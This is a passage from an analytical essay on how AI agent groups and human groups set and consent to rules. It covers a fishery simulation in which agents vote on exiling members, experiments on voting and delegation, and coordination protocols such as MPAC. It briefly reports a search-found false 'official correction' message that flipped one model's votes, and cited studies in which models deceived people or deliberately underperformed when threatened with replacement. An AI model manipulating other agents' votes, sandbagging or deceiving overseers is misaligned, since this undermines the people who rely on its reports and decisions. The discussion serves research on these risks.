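Making laws seems to have helped when there was enough fish, but the evidence isn't firm. Rehm paired each group that had laws with one that didn't. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3 only the group without them did. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 3.5% of the time, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and a standard correction for that raises the figure to 21%. The effect also varied between models. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 went from three to one.

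### When the lake can't feed everyone

Under fatal scarcity, the lake eventually produces 28 tons a round, exactly enough for four agents. To avoid starvation, the group needs either stored food or fewer members. Rehm tried three changes to the majority vote. In one, a dictator could enact any valid law without a vote. In another, the models reasoned at length before proposing and voting. In the third, the treasury started with 100 tons, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law.

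| Fatal scarcity, 40 runs each | Lasted without starvation | Laws enacted per run | Exile laws passed | Members left, in runs that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 3.7 | 5 of 147 | 1.8 |
| Dictator | 15.0% | 3.3 | 32 of 32 | 1.7 |
| Majority vote, extended reasoning | 27.5% | 10.6 | 47 of 156 | 2.2 |
| Majority vote, stocked treasury | 27.5% | 5.0 | 5 of 49 | 4.3 |

The last column matters because the measure of success ignores agents that the group removes on purpose. A run in which the group expels four members and the fifth survives counts as a success. Runs with extended reasoning and runs with a stocked treasury both succeeded 27.5% of the time, but all eleven successes with extended reasoning involved expulsions, while ten of the eleven with a stocked treasury kept all five members. Among groups without a stocked treasury, those that lasted to the end had about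 two members left on average, although the lake could have fed four.

The treasury held enough food to cover a shortfall of 7 tons a round for all 12 rounds, but 29 of the 40 groups with a stocked treasury failed. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in every run and five of the eight models succeeded in none, so the food didn't help agents that couldn't agree on how to share it or keep fish in the lake.

The dictator's results are weaker than they look in the table. The difference between 15.0% and 2.5% isn't statistically significant, and four of the dictator's six successes came from one model, Qwen 3.5 122B. Dictators also passed slightly fewer laws than majorities, because they proposed far fewer. Rehm points out that this makes it impossible to tell how much of the result was due to concentrated power and how much to inactivity. A dictator that reasoned at length might have done better, but Rehm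 didn't test one.

Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people do better by following it. By that standard, this dictator's claim to legitimacy is weak. It may have saved a few more groups, but the agents it expelled did not do better under it, and the simulation didn't allow any law to expel the dictator.

### Laws that failed at the vote

Under majority rule, the groups thought of exile but rarely ratified it in the vote that makes a proposal binding. Across the three versions of the lake, agents made 2,171 valid proposals. Catch limits were the most common and passed 35.4% of the time. Exile laws whose preview showed who would have to leave made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these laws passed.

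The 1.6% includes votes in the version with plenty of fish, where rejecting exile was sensible. But the rate was hardly higher under fatal scarcity, where 2 of 118 proposals passed. Voters had good reason to object to 91 of those 118, which would have removed two or more agents at once when removing one would have been enough. But poor drafting doesn't explain all the rejections, because only one of the 27 proposals to remove a single agent passed, and by then another agent had already starved.

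Self-interest explains some of the rest. Agents nearly always wrote exile laws in general terms, such as removing the newest members, and learned from the preview whom the law would exile. In the groups that faced fatal scarcity and voted without extended reasoning, agents supported exile laws they had written 66% of the time when the preview listed only other agents, and 19% of the time when it listed the agent that wrote the law. But even agents that a law would have spared rarely voted for it.

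The single success under ordinary majority voting came from the only law that passed with more than one name in its preview. The law removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. It was described as a fair lottery, but its program instead sorted the agents by how long they had been active.

### Hiding the name and delaying the removal

Exile laws passed more often, 7.1% of the time, when the preview showed nobody leaving. This could happen if a law removed agents only when the stock fell below a certain level, and the stock was still above that level at the time of the vote.

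To find out why, Rehm took a law from an earlier run and varied the stock level that triggered it. The law limited catches in an emergency and removed any agent that couldn't catch enough to survive. With a high trigger, it removed an agent at once, and the eight models, whose ballots named that agent, approved it on 8.3% of ballots. With a low trigger, the law had no immediate effect, and the models approved it on 54.7% of ballots.

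A follow-up varied the name and the timing separately:

| Ballots in favour | Agent named | Agent not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal later, if the stock falls | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Delay affected support more than anonymity did, and the effect of adding a name depended on whose it was. Adding another agent's name to a delayed removal lowered support from 56% to 51%, while adding the voter's own name lowered it from 54% to 15%.

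Most of those voting on the delayed version had noticed the removal, since about two thirds mentioned it in their reasons. When the ballot showed the full program instead of a summary, even more mentioned it, yet support for the delayed law was still 35%, compared with 4% for the immediate one.

Preferring the delayed law isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because changing the trigger changes what the law does as well as what the ballot shows. The immediate law is certain to expel someone, while the delayed one does so only if the stock falls to 10 tons, which may never happen. In the full simulation, 28 of the 31 laws that passed with a name in the preview later removed a member, compared with 24 of the 66 delayed ones. Rehm's comparison shows that agents judge a conditional threat much more leniently than an immediate expulsion, but part of the gap is a reasonable response to a smaller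 risk.

### Votes as consent

For a majority vote to count as consent, the voters should understand the law, and their answers shouldn't depend too much on how the question is worded. The agents often met the first condition but not the second.

In a larger set of 5,760 ballots, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that permanently removed one named agent. The law stayed the same apart from the name, while the amount of fish and a short note at the top of the instructions varied.

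| Note added to the instructions | Yes to removing another agent | Yes to own removal | Yes to own removal under fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | 34% |
| Duty to the community | 56% | 51% | 91% |
| Put your own survival first | 63% | 1% | 3% |
| The removed agent won't survive for long | 40% | 8% | 23% |
| Removal requires a proven violation and a warning | 23% | 5% | 14% |

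The note about duty did more than remind agents of the community, because it also contained praise for agents that pass such laws and a promise that the group's survival would reward their sacrifice. Still, whoever writes the instructions can move agents from almost always refusing their own removal to almost always accepting it. If 91% of agents agree to leave after reading that note, their agreement is better evidence of what the note's author wanted than of what the agents or their principals want.

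False information can have a similar effect. Rehm used an automated search to find a message that would change the vote of one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. The winning message, written as an official correction, falsely stated that fish were scarce and that the agent facing removal had consented and would get support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37.

The last row of the table is more encouraging for anyone who wants agents to care about legitimacy. The law on the ballot met none of the conditions in that note. Learning that the law broke the rules for removing members reduced support for expelling another agent by 28 percentage points, while learning that the expelled agent would not survive for long reduced it by 10. These voters checked the procedure much as agents check the issuer in Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum's account. But the note told them what the proper procedure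 was, so this check also depended on the person writing the instructions.

### Five votes from one model

In each of Rehm's live runs, a single model played all five fishers, wrote the laws, summarised them for the ballot and cast the votes. Copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes, which weakens the case for trusting a majority of them. On the 5,760 fixed ballots, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in standard mode gave the same answer all five times Rehm repeated a question, so five ballots from either model are more like one opinion than five independent ones.

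In the full simulation, the copies had different catches and memories and didn't always agree. Some laws passed by three votes to two. But the large number of ballots still makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The follow-up on names and timing used 1,913 ballots from only eight models. When Rehm counted each model once, none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

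Groups of copies of one model may also be a poor guide to mixed groups, which are more likely in open systems. Seyedin and colleagues found that Qwen Plus contributed nothing in groups of its own copies without a manager or any communication. In mixed groups with an elected manager and open discussion, it contributed about 19 of its 20 tokens. The other agents, the manager and the discussion may all have helped to raise its contribution. Without the manager, four copies of Claude could still keep one Qwen agent cooperating for all 20 rounds. But when mixed groups without a manager also contained Grok, which rarely contributed when left to itself, Claude and Qwen had both drifted towards contributing nothing by the end.

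## Human groups that choose their rules and groups that are given them

Niranjani and colleagues compared constitutions that AI agents voted for with constitutions the researchers imposed, but the two kinds contained different rules, so the experiment can't show whether agents follow a rule more willingly because they chose it. Economists have studied this question in people by giving the same rule to groups that voted for it and to groups that had no say.

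Even then, the comparison can mislead. A group that votes to fine selfish behaviour probably has more cooperative members than a group that votes against the fine. If it then cooperates more, the difference may be due entirely to its members and not to the vote.

### A vote that a computer could override

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, separated the two explanations. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a random partner from the group. The students then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected while the other player cooperated. The fine was 12 points, and 50 points were worth a dollar.

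| A player's points | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 50 | 10 |
| It defects, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| It defects, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

With the fine, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. The fine encourages cooperation only mildly, because a player who cooperates still loses 30 points if the other defects and gains just 2 if the other cooperates. Cooperating yields more points on average than defecting only if the probability that the other cooperates is above 30/32, or about 94%.

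After the vote, the computer decided at random whether each group's votes would count. If they did, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. If they didn't, the computer chose at random whether to introduce the fine. The students learned whether there was a fine and whether their votes had decided it, but not how many people had voted for it. They then played ten more rounds.

Just over half of the students, 53%, voted for the fine. In the first round after the vote, these percentages of them cooperated:

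| | Fine, by vote | Fine, by computer | No fine, by vote | No fine, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Voted against it | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| Everyone | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

The fine worked better in groups that had voted for it, where 72% of students cooperated, than in groups that got it from the computer, where 50% did. But supporters made up 76% of the students in the first kind of group and only 52% in the second, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared students who had voted the same way. Chance decided whose votes counted, so supporters in the two kinds of group should be much alike. Among supporters, 82% cooperated after a vote and 58% after the computer's decision. The origin of the fine made no difference to how often opponents cooperated in that round.

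By the same figures, cooperation in groups whose votes counted was 55 percentage points higher with the fine than without it. The larger share of supporters accounts for about 4 of these points. The fine itself, measured in the groups where the computer decided, accounts for 35, and having chosen it accounts for the remaining 15. (The paper prints 36 and 14 because of a small arithmetic error.) The fine's effect was therefore over 40% larger when the group had chosen it.

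A stricter check compares only groups that split two against two, since these could have ended up with or without the fine even when their votes counted. Over the last ten rounds, members of these groups cooperated 52% of the time when the fine came from the vote and 44% when it came from the computer. The difference is in the same direction, but with only 11 such groups it isn't statistically significant.

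Letting every group vote produced about as much cooperation as imposing the fine on every group, so these results don't mean that a designer should always let the group decide. Averaged over all the groups whose votes counted, cooperation was 43% in the first round after the vote and 37% over all ten rounds. In groups where the computer imposed the fine, it was 50% in the first round and 33% over all ten. The benefit of choosing a good rule went only to groups that chose it, and many groups rejected the fine and then mostly defected.

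Groups can also pick the less effective of two rules. In *Choosing the Stick or the Carrot*, Sutter, Haigner and Kocher let people in a public goods game vote on whether they could reward or punish one another. Cooperation was higher when groups chose the arrangement themselves, but they usually voted for rewards, although punishment kept cooperation higher. *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions*, a later review by Dal Bó, one of the Brown researchers, presents a further experiment which suggests that support for an efficient rule depends on how well voters understand their situation. In the Brown experiment, too, students with higher maths scores were more likely to vote for the fine.

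### Why choosing a rule might matter

One possible explanation is that a successful vote gives students information about one another, while a decision by the computer does not. A student who learns that the group voted for the fine can infer that the others are fairly likely to have supported it, and may expect them to cooperate.

To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran more sessions with 148 new students. This time the computer nearly always overrode the vote, but the students learned whether at least two or at most two members of their group had voted for the fine. Supporters who learned that at least two had voted for it had the same information as supporters in a group that had voted it in, but only 62.5% of them cooperated, compared with 82% after a real vote. By this measure, information explains only about a fifth of the effect. However, the new sessions took place in 2009 and the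 real votes in 2006, so students were not randomly assigned to the two groups being compared.

The supporters also cannot simply have been maximising their points based on accurate expectations. In groups that voted for the fine, 72% of students cooperated in the next round. Against a partner who cooperates at that rate, cooperating earns about 39 points on average and defecting about 46. The supporters who cooperated either overestimated how likely the others were to cooperate or cared about something besides that round's points, such as keeping to a rule they had asked for.

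*The Democracy Effect* reanalyses the Brown data with a different statistical method and confirms the original result. But it finds no effect of choosing in a second experiment, where people did real work and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort. If people worked harder simply because they were proud of having chosen a policy, the effect should have appeared there too. Its absence suggests that choosing matters mainly when people have to rely on one another, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

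### How often the effect appears

*Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) reviews experiments on whether people cooperate more under rules they have chosen. It lists about two dozen papers that found a benefit and 16 with mixed, null or negative results, and concludes that the benefit is not an established regularity. This count doesn't measure the size of the effects, and it may favour positive results, since papers that find nothing are often harder to publish.

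They describe three ways a vote can raise cooperation. Groups with more cooperative members may be more likely to adopt the rule, the effect that the override design removes. A vote can also signal that the voter intends to cooperate, which encourages people who are willing to cooperate if others do. Finally, people may feel more obliged to follow a rule they helped make.

Several of the experiments they review support the idea that voting acts as a signal. In one, groups voted on the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and voting helped much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, where one person's vote reveals less about a future partner. In another, voting raised contributions only when people could also talk beforehand and make non-binding promises.

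Markussen and Tyran cite studies in which choosing a rule by vote had no effect or did harm, especially among people the majority had overruled. They also suspect that culture matters, because a vote seems to make a rule more legitimate in some places but not others. They expect a stronger effect where people value equal rights and participation than where they value hierarchy.

The benefit may not last beyond the people who voted. In *Inherited Institutions*, a first generation of players voted on a rule, and a second generation then played under the result. The first generation cooperated more under a rule it had adopted by vote than under the same rule imposed at random, but the second generation showed no such benefit. The second generation also cooperated less when the first had voted the rule down than when the rule was absent by chance. One version of the paper describes this drop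 as about the same size as in the first generation, while another calls it marginal. A group whose members change may therefore need to vote again from time to time to keep the benefit.

### Electing one person to decide for everyone

In the Brown experiment, people voted on a rule and then made their own choices, but groups can also elect somebody to choose for them. Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011) tested this in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, using a public goods game with groups of nine. Each person received 100 tokens per period, and every token in the common pool returned 0.15 tokens to each member. If everyone contributed all their tokens, each person ended up with 135, but a person who kept all their tokens while the other eight contributed all of theirs got 220.

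All 24 groups first played five periods in which each member decided alone. They then played at least 15 more periods under one of four arrangements:

- Members kept deciding alone (four groups).
- Members decided alone, after up to 90 seconds of online chat (four groups).
- Members elected an allocator every period (eight groups).
- Members chatted and then elected an allocator (eight groups).

The allocator decided how much each of the nine members, including the allocator, would contribute. Nobody could refuse or appeal. The only check was the next election, and voters could see how much each candidate had given on average in the first five periods.

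Contributions had fallen to about 15% by the end of those periods. Where members kept deciding alone, contributions fell further, to about 1% by period 20. Chat raised them above 80% at first, but they later dropped to 13%. In the groups with elected allocators, average contributions stayed above 85% throughout, with or without chat.

An allocator could exploit the others in two obvious ways. The allocator could contribute nothing and make everyone else contribute everything, or share the advantage with four allies, who could then keep re-electing the allocator by five votes to four.

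| Allocator's decision | Allocator gets | Others get | Share of decisions | Re-elected next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine contribute everything | 135 | 135 each | 72.8% | 93.3% |
| Everyone but the allocator contributes | 220 | 120 each | 6.9% | 30% |
| Four contribute, five keep everything | 160 | Allies 160, the rest 60 | 3.4% | 60% |

The remaining decisions fitted none of these patterns. Nearly three quarters of the decisions were therefore both efficient and equal. Even the allocators who exempted only themselves left the others with 120 tokens, more than the 100 they would have had if nobody contributed. Under a majority coalition, the minority would have been better off with no allocator. By Raz's standard of whether people do better under an authority, allocators who exempted only themselves still have some claim to legitimacy here, but those who ran a majority coalition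 have none over the minority.

Only two groups used the coalition. In one, the allocator suggested it openly in the chat after several periods of full contributions, saying that it would "turn us against each other". Four others agreed, but the coalition broke down for a time when the allocator punished an ally for not promising a vote.

Hamman and colleagues attribute the generally good results to the choice of allocator. In their first election, 10 of the 16 groups chose the person who had contributed most in the opening periods. As allocators, the highest contributors made everyone contribute fully in 78% of their decisions, compared with 85% for people in the middle and 17% for the lowest contributors. Voters therefore needed to avoid the least generous person, but any of the others would usually do. The two groups with the worst results had both elected their lowest contributor.

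The experiment had no groups with an appointed allocator, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the election and how much from having one person decide. Markussen and Tyran describe studies that make this comparison. In Uganda, monitors with the power to sanction free riders got more cooperation when the group had elected them than when the researchers chose them at random. But in Markussen and Tyran's own 2017 experiment, elected leaders who set everybody's contributions behaved no better than appointed ones. Selfish candidates in that experiment could imitate generous ones before the election. Hamman's participants had no reason to pretend during the opening periods, because they didn't yet know there would be elections.

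### When people could refuse the allocator

In the first experiment, the researchers imposed elections, and the participants chose only who held the post. In a second experiment, with 12 new groups, people decided each period whether to join. Those who joined elected one of themselves as allocator, and the allocator set their contributions. The rest made their own decisions but still received their share of the pool.

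This creates another social dilemma, because a person who stays out can keep all 100 tokens and still benefit from what the allocator makes the others contribute. Without chat, few people joined, and groups contributed only 11% of their tokens on average, about as little as with no allocator. With chat, they contributed 60%. Three of the six groups with chat contributed everything in most periods, while contributions in the other three collapsed.

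The successful groups agreed in the chat that the allocator would make everyone contribute fully if everybody joined, but that nobody under the allocator would contribute if even one person stayed out. This removed the gain from staying out, since there would be nothing to share. In one group where only five people had joined, the allocator carried out the threat and explained that too many had quit. Once a group had settled on full contributions, it hardly needed to discuss the matter again.

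A system that would benefit everyone can fail if each person has to consent to it separately. Making each person's consent conditional on everyone else's solves this problem, but it also lets any one person make the whole arrangement fail.

### Assigned work goals and the value of a reason

At work, a manager can assign a target or set it together with the people who have to reach it. In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether this matters. Latham's experiments had found that helping to set a goal made no substantial difference to commitment or performance. Erez argued, with support from her own experiments, that people accept a goal more readily after a group discussion and perform better as a result. *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective column from SIOP, a professional society for work psychologists, describes how they settled most of the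 dispute.

With a colleague, Edwin Locke, as mediator, they went through each other's studies and found several differences in procedure. Latham had used tasks that people considered important, and a supervisor or experimenter had set the goal with one person at a time. Erez had used simulated tasks and discussions among five or six people. Latham had worked in North America and Erez in Israel, a more collectivist society. In some of Erez's studies, people had set their own goal before receiving a different one, which may have annoyed them.

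Some differences between the two researchers' procedures had never appeared in the published articles. Latham's instructions for an assigned goal thanked people for taking part, explained who had commissioned the work and why, and described the goal as difficult but attainable. Erez's gave the score to reach and the number of minutes allowed. She had also encouraged people about their ability only when they took part in setting the goal. Erez had thus compared a curt order with a discussion plus added encouragement, while Latham had compared a friendly explanation with a discussion.

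Latham and Erez then designed four experiments together and published them with Locke in 1988. They agreed that a "tell and sell" goal, which a manager assigns and justifies, was as effective as one that people had helped to set. Both kinds produced commitment and good performance. Task importance, group discussion and cultural values had little or no effect. The earlier disagreement therefore came largely from how the experimenters presented the assigned goals, although SIOP notes that some differences of opinion remained.

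Encouraging people about their ability, telling them to reject goals they disagreed with, and having them first set their own goal each affected their commitment but not their performance. A manager who measured only commitment might conclude that a procedure was working when it had not improved performance.

Taking part can also help people understand the task. A discussion about how many reports to finish by Friday easily turns into one about how to write them faster. People who join it may do better because they have learned a method rather than because they feel more committed to the target. A manager could get the same benefit by assigning the target and explaining the method. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to give everyone the same advice and vary only who sets the goal.

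Giving people a reason for a goal has some of the same effects as discussing it with them. It lets them judge whether the goal serves a purpose beyond the manager's own interest, which is one of Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum's conditions for recognising a norm. But the experiments measured commitment and performance, and a manager can "sell" a bad goal to people who would have rejected it if they had known more.

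The result can be reconciled with the benefits of voting in the Brown experiment, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma needs to know whether others will cooperate, whereas a worker with an individual target doesn't. The real-work experiment in *The Democracy Effect* fits this explanation.

### Using the same designs with software agents

Researchers could easily repeat the override experiment with language models. The agents would vote on a rule, the program would ignore some votes at random, and each agent would learn whether the rule came from the vote or from the program.

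Software agents also allow a cleaner test than people do. A researcher can copy an agent after it has voted, with its memory intact, and tell one copy that the vote introduced the rule and the other that the program imposed it. The copies have the same character and history, so the researcher would not have to assume, as with people, that those who vote alike are alike. The main risk is that the agents respond only to an approving phrase in the message that announces the rule, and not to the rule's origin. Researchers would have to check for this, because in the simulated fishery a short note in the instructions was enough to change how most agents voted on their own removal.

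The human results are a less certain guide to what such a test would find. An agent can infer from a successful vote that others are likely to cooperate, so this part of the effect might carry over to agents. It would probably be weak among copies of one model, because an agent that can predict the others' votes learns little from them. The effects of pride in one's own rule and of resentment in an outvoted minority may not carry over at all, although language models learn from text written by people and may imitate either reaction without feeling it.

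The effect of voting in the Brown experiment may also be limited to people who calculate less. Among supporters of the fine with below-average maths scores, 86% cooperated after a vote and 38% after the computer's decision. Among those with higher scores, the figures were 77% and 76%. Each of the groups that got the fine from the computer had only 16 or 17 students, so this difference could easily be chance. If it is real, agents that work out their payoffs carefully may not show the effect.

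Hamman's groups could judge candidates by what they had done before anyone knew there would be a vote. The most useful lesson for elections in a multi-agent system is that its builders could give voters a similar record from an agent's earlier tasks, which would be harder to fake than a campaign statement. However, an agent that expected elections might still behave well only until it was elected.

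Explanations may help software agents even if the agents can't resent a curt order. Unless an agent knows why its principal wants a target, it can't tell when reaching the target would defeat the purpose. Knowing the reason also lets it notice situations that its instructions don't cover.

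## Who sets the goals in current AI agent systems

People who use AI agent systems today usually set the goal themselves rather than asking the agents to agree on one. A supervising agent then splits the goal into subtasks, which other agents carry out. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software project with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. These agents do different jobs, but none has an objective of its own beyond getting the code written. By contrast, an agent that trades in a market for its owner's profit can ignore or undermine what the market's operator wants.

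Agents that all answer to one principal don't need a negotiation protocol because, as *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) points out, they can take any disagreement to that principal, who decides. But the system may still do something the principal didn't ask for.

### How a goal changes on the way down

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares a supervising agent to an employer who can't watch the staff. Economists call the gap between what the employer wanted and what the staff delivered "agency loss". It arises when the staff know things the employer doesn't and also want something different. If an agent has the same aim as its supervisor and reports truthfully, its extra knowledge does no harm.

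Private information is hard to avoid in these systems. Suppose a supervising agent asks another agent to check 200 invoices for duplicates and gets a two-line summary. The supervisor doesn't see the text the other agent read, usually doesn't see its reasoning, and could make little sense of the numbers inside the model that produced the answer. It could ask for everything, but then it would have to do most of the checking itself.

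Economists distinguish two forms of the problem. With hidden information, the agent has information about itself that the supervisor lacks when assigning the job, such as that it reads scanned invoices poorly. With hidden action, the supervisor can't observe what the agent does afterwards, such as whether it opened all 200 files. Testing agents before choosing one helps with hidden information, while monitoring the agent or rewarding it for results helps with hidden action.

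Rauba and colleagues illustrate rewards with the example of a goldmine. The miner finds $2,000 worth of gold with a probability of two thirds if he works hard and one third if he doesn't. Otherwise he finds $500 worth. On a fixed wage he has no reason to work hard, so the owner pays the minimum of zero and expects $1,000. With a bonus of $100 for the larger find, the miner works hard and the owner expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus. A smaller bonus could also work. If the miner considers the effort of hard work equivalent to losing $10 and cares only about his average pay, any bonus above $30 is enough, because hard work raises his chance of getting it from one third to two thirds.

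The arrangement in the mine works because the miner can't fake gold, but a supervising agent that judges the invoice check by the number of duplicates found may get a long list of false duplicates. Software agents also don't need wages, so the nearest equivalents are the feedback a model receives in training and the choice of which agent gets the next task.

It is less clear how often agents in ordinary use have aims that differ from their supervisor's. Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments in which models deceived people or deliberately underperformed. Many of these experiments used staged situations, such as a threat to replace the model. They show that the problem can occur, but the staged ones are a poor guide to how often it occurs in routine work such as checking invoices.

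Some goals also go wrong even when no one's aims conflict. A supervisor can forget a subtask, as when the kitchen rota left out the floor. Better incentives wouldn't fix this, but agents that knew what the subtasks were for could report that something was missing.

### Rules above the user's goal

The person who types in the goal has only partial control over it. The company that developed the model has already limited what the model will do, and a second company, the operator, may have added its own limits when it built a product on the model.

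OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. The 2025 versions set out a chain of command that ranked OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and finally default behaviors, which operators and users could change. An operator could therefore restrict a model to questions about cooking, and a user could choose the recipe, but neither could authorize it to help build a biological weapon.

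*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value.

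The fixed boundaries work much like Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws, which left each programmer free to choose a robot's destination. Serving what people value, by contrast, is itself a goal. If a user's instruction conflicts with the user's apparent purpose, the model has to judge which to follow, so it sets part of the goal. OpenAI accepts this, arguing that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. It has also retired much of its detailed guidance on style and is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. Giving reasons in this way resembles Latham and Erez's "tell and sell" goals, which managers assigned with an explanation.

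Users have some say in the rules a model follows, because they can switch to another company's model. That is a weak form of consent if the alternatives have similar rules, and people who are affected by a model but don't use it don't have that option. A developer could still defend its rules on Raz's grounds if people do better when models follow them. That defence is easier to make for a ban on helping with weapons than for a rule about how to discuss politics.

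A developer's rules also apply only to its own models. If a system combines models from three companies, its agents follow three sets of rules, and none of the companies has considered how those sets interact. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, makes a related point about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. The method shapes one model's dispositions during training. Ghoroghi argues that "no polity has ever relied on good character alone", and that a building shared by many agents therefore also needs rules that apply to all of them while they run.

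### When nobody can decide for everyone

Alice and Bob are engineers who work on the same software. Alice's agent wants to fix a security flaw, and Bob's agent wants to remove duplicated code. Both agents plan to change the same two files. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent, so the agents have no common supervisor to decide which goes first.

MPAC is a set of rules for the messages that such agents exchange. Qian and colleagues identify three ways to resolve a dispute when no one has authority over everybody. The principals can reach an agreement, apply an arbitration policy that they adopted beforehand, or take the dispute to an arbiter they have all accepted. A dispute goes through these steps:

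1. Each agent announces what it intends to do, which files or other resources it will touch, how urgent the work is, and when the announcement expires.
2. A coordinator, a program to which all the agents are connected, compares the announcements and sends out a conflict report if two of them overlap.
3. Each agent replies that it has seen the report, accepts it or disputes it, and can give its reasons.
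4. If the agents don't settle the matter, one of them can escalate it to the arbiter, whose decision is binding.
5. If nobody decides in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed files and rejects further changes to them.

MPAC requires agents to announce their intentions in the stricter of its two modes and recommends it in the other. The coordinator checks that whoever issues a decision has the right to. In early drafts of such protocols, an agent could declare itself the arbiter and then approve its own proposals. MPAC prevents this by granting the arbiter role only to agents that the session's policy authorises. However, an agent with the role of "owner" may also resolve a dispute before it is escalated, and the paper doesn't explain what happens if one of two owners rules in its own favour.

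The freeze stops either agent from winning by acting first. But like the veto in the social delegation cycle, it favours whoever prefers the status quo. Bob could delay Alice's security fix just by disputing it. An arbiter who responds quickly reduces this advantage.

The coordinator can detect only the overlaps that the announcements reveal, so if Bob's agent doesn't mention a file, there will be no early warning. A later check limits the damage. Each agent must state which version of a file it started from, and the coordinator rejects the change if someone else has altered the file since.

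### Seven demonstrations and one benchmark

Qian and colleagues tried MPAC in seven live scenarios with agents running on Anthropic's Claude models. In the first, Alice's agent argued that the security flaw was critical and should come first. Bob's agent agreed and offered to wait. When Bob's agent later submitted changes based on the old files, the coordinator rejected them, and the agent redid its work on the new version.

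In another example, agents for a father, a mother and a child planned a five-day trip. The father's agent claimed days 2 and 3 for camping, while the mother's agent requested a $220 boutique guesthouse on day 2. They agreed on the guesthouse for day 2 and camping for day 3. The coordinator then accepted the whole itinerary at once, so that no one could carry out only the parts they preferred.

In a third case, two agents argued over each other's plans until one took the dispute to another Claude agent instructed to act as a judge.

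These runs show that the messages work, but they are an easy test of negotiation. All the agents ran on models from one company, and a security fix is an obvious priority. In the family scenario, the instructions also described each person's level of authority. MPAC has no equivalent of the bargaining weights that a jointly owned machine needs, so the terms of a compromise depend on the agents' instructions and how hard each agent bargains. The family had also already decided to take a trip together. MPAC coordinates what the agents do about a joint goal that someone else has to set.

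The benchmark measured how quickly three agents reviewed a change that affected three connected parts of a program, first working one after another with people passing messages between them, and then working simultaneously under MPAC.

| Seconds | One after another | With MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total time until the work was finished | 131.8 | 27.4 |
| Agents' own decision time, added together | 63.1 | 57.1 |
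| Waiting, messages and rework, added together | 68.7 | 3.0 |

The review was 4.8 times faster with MPAC, but the agents in that version both waited less and worked simultaneously instead of taking turns. Less waiting alone would have reduced the total from 132 seconds to about 60, and working simultaneously reduced it further to 27. Agents working simultaneously without MPAC might have saved some of the same time, but the benchmark didn't test this. Qian and colleagues ran each version only once, and they describe the result as a demonstration that a large difference is possible.

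The coordinator is MPAC's main weak point. MPAC assumes the coordinator is honest, but companies that don't trust one another may not agree on who should run it. If the coordinator stops working, the agents have to stop making changes until it recovers.

### From a mission to a binding contract

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose to remove the need for a trusted company by putting the rules on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls. The rules take the form of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run as written. An agent that wants to be paid for a task has to go through the contract, whoever owns the agent. There are three layers of contracts:

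| Layer | What it settles | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | The purpose of the whole system, its hard limits and who may take part | People |
| Procedural | How agents make rules, carry out tasks and deal with disputes | People |
| Task | Subtasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Agents |

The agents can't change either of the upper two layers. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the agents therefore govern their tasks but not their institutions. A related paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), describes a plan to extend the same kind of system from a single enterprise to joint ventures, supply chains and eventually a worldwide network of services.

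In a worked example, the mission is to fetch a list of web pages, classify each page by topic and combine the results into a report. Separate agents propose, regulate and codify it:

1. A registry agent checks every participant's identity and requires a reputation score of at least 400 out of 1,000.
2. A legislative agent divides the mission into three tasks (fetching, classifying and reporting) and gives each a budget and a time limit.
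3. Two producer agents bid for the tasks. They put down a deposit with each bid, which they can lose if they fail.
4. A regulatory agent checks the deposits, the software the producers plan to use, and whether one producer is getting too much of the work. It approves all five bids.
5. A codification agent turns the plan into contracts and checks them against the limits that people have set.
6. The legislative and regulatory agents both sign, and the contracts take effect.

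In terms of the social delegation cycle, the joint goal came from outside the group. One agent wrote the plan for dividing the mission, without a vote, and the producers negotiated over part of the work, deciding only which tasks to bid for.

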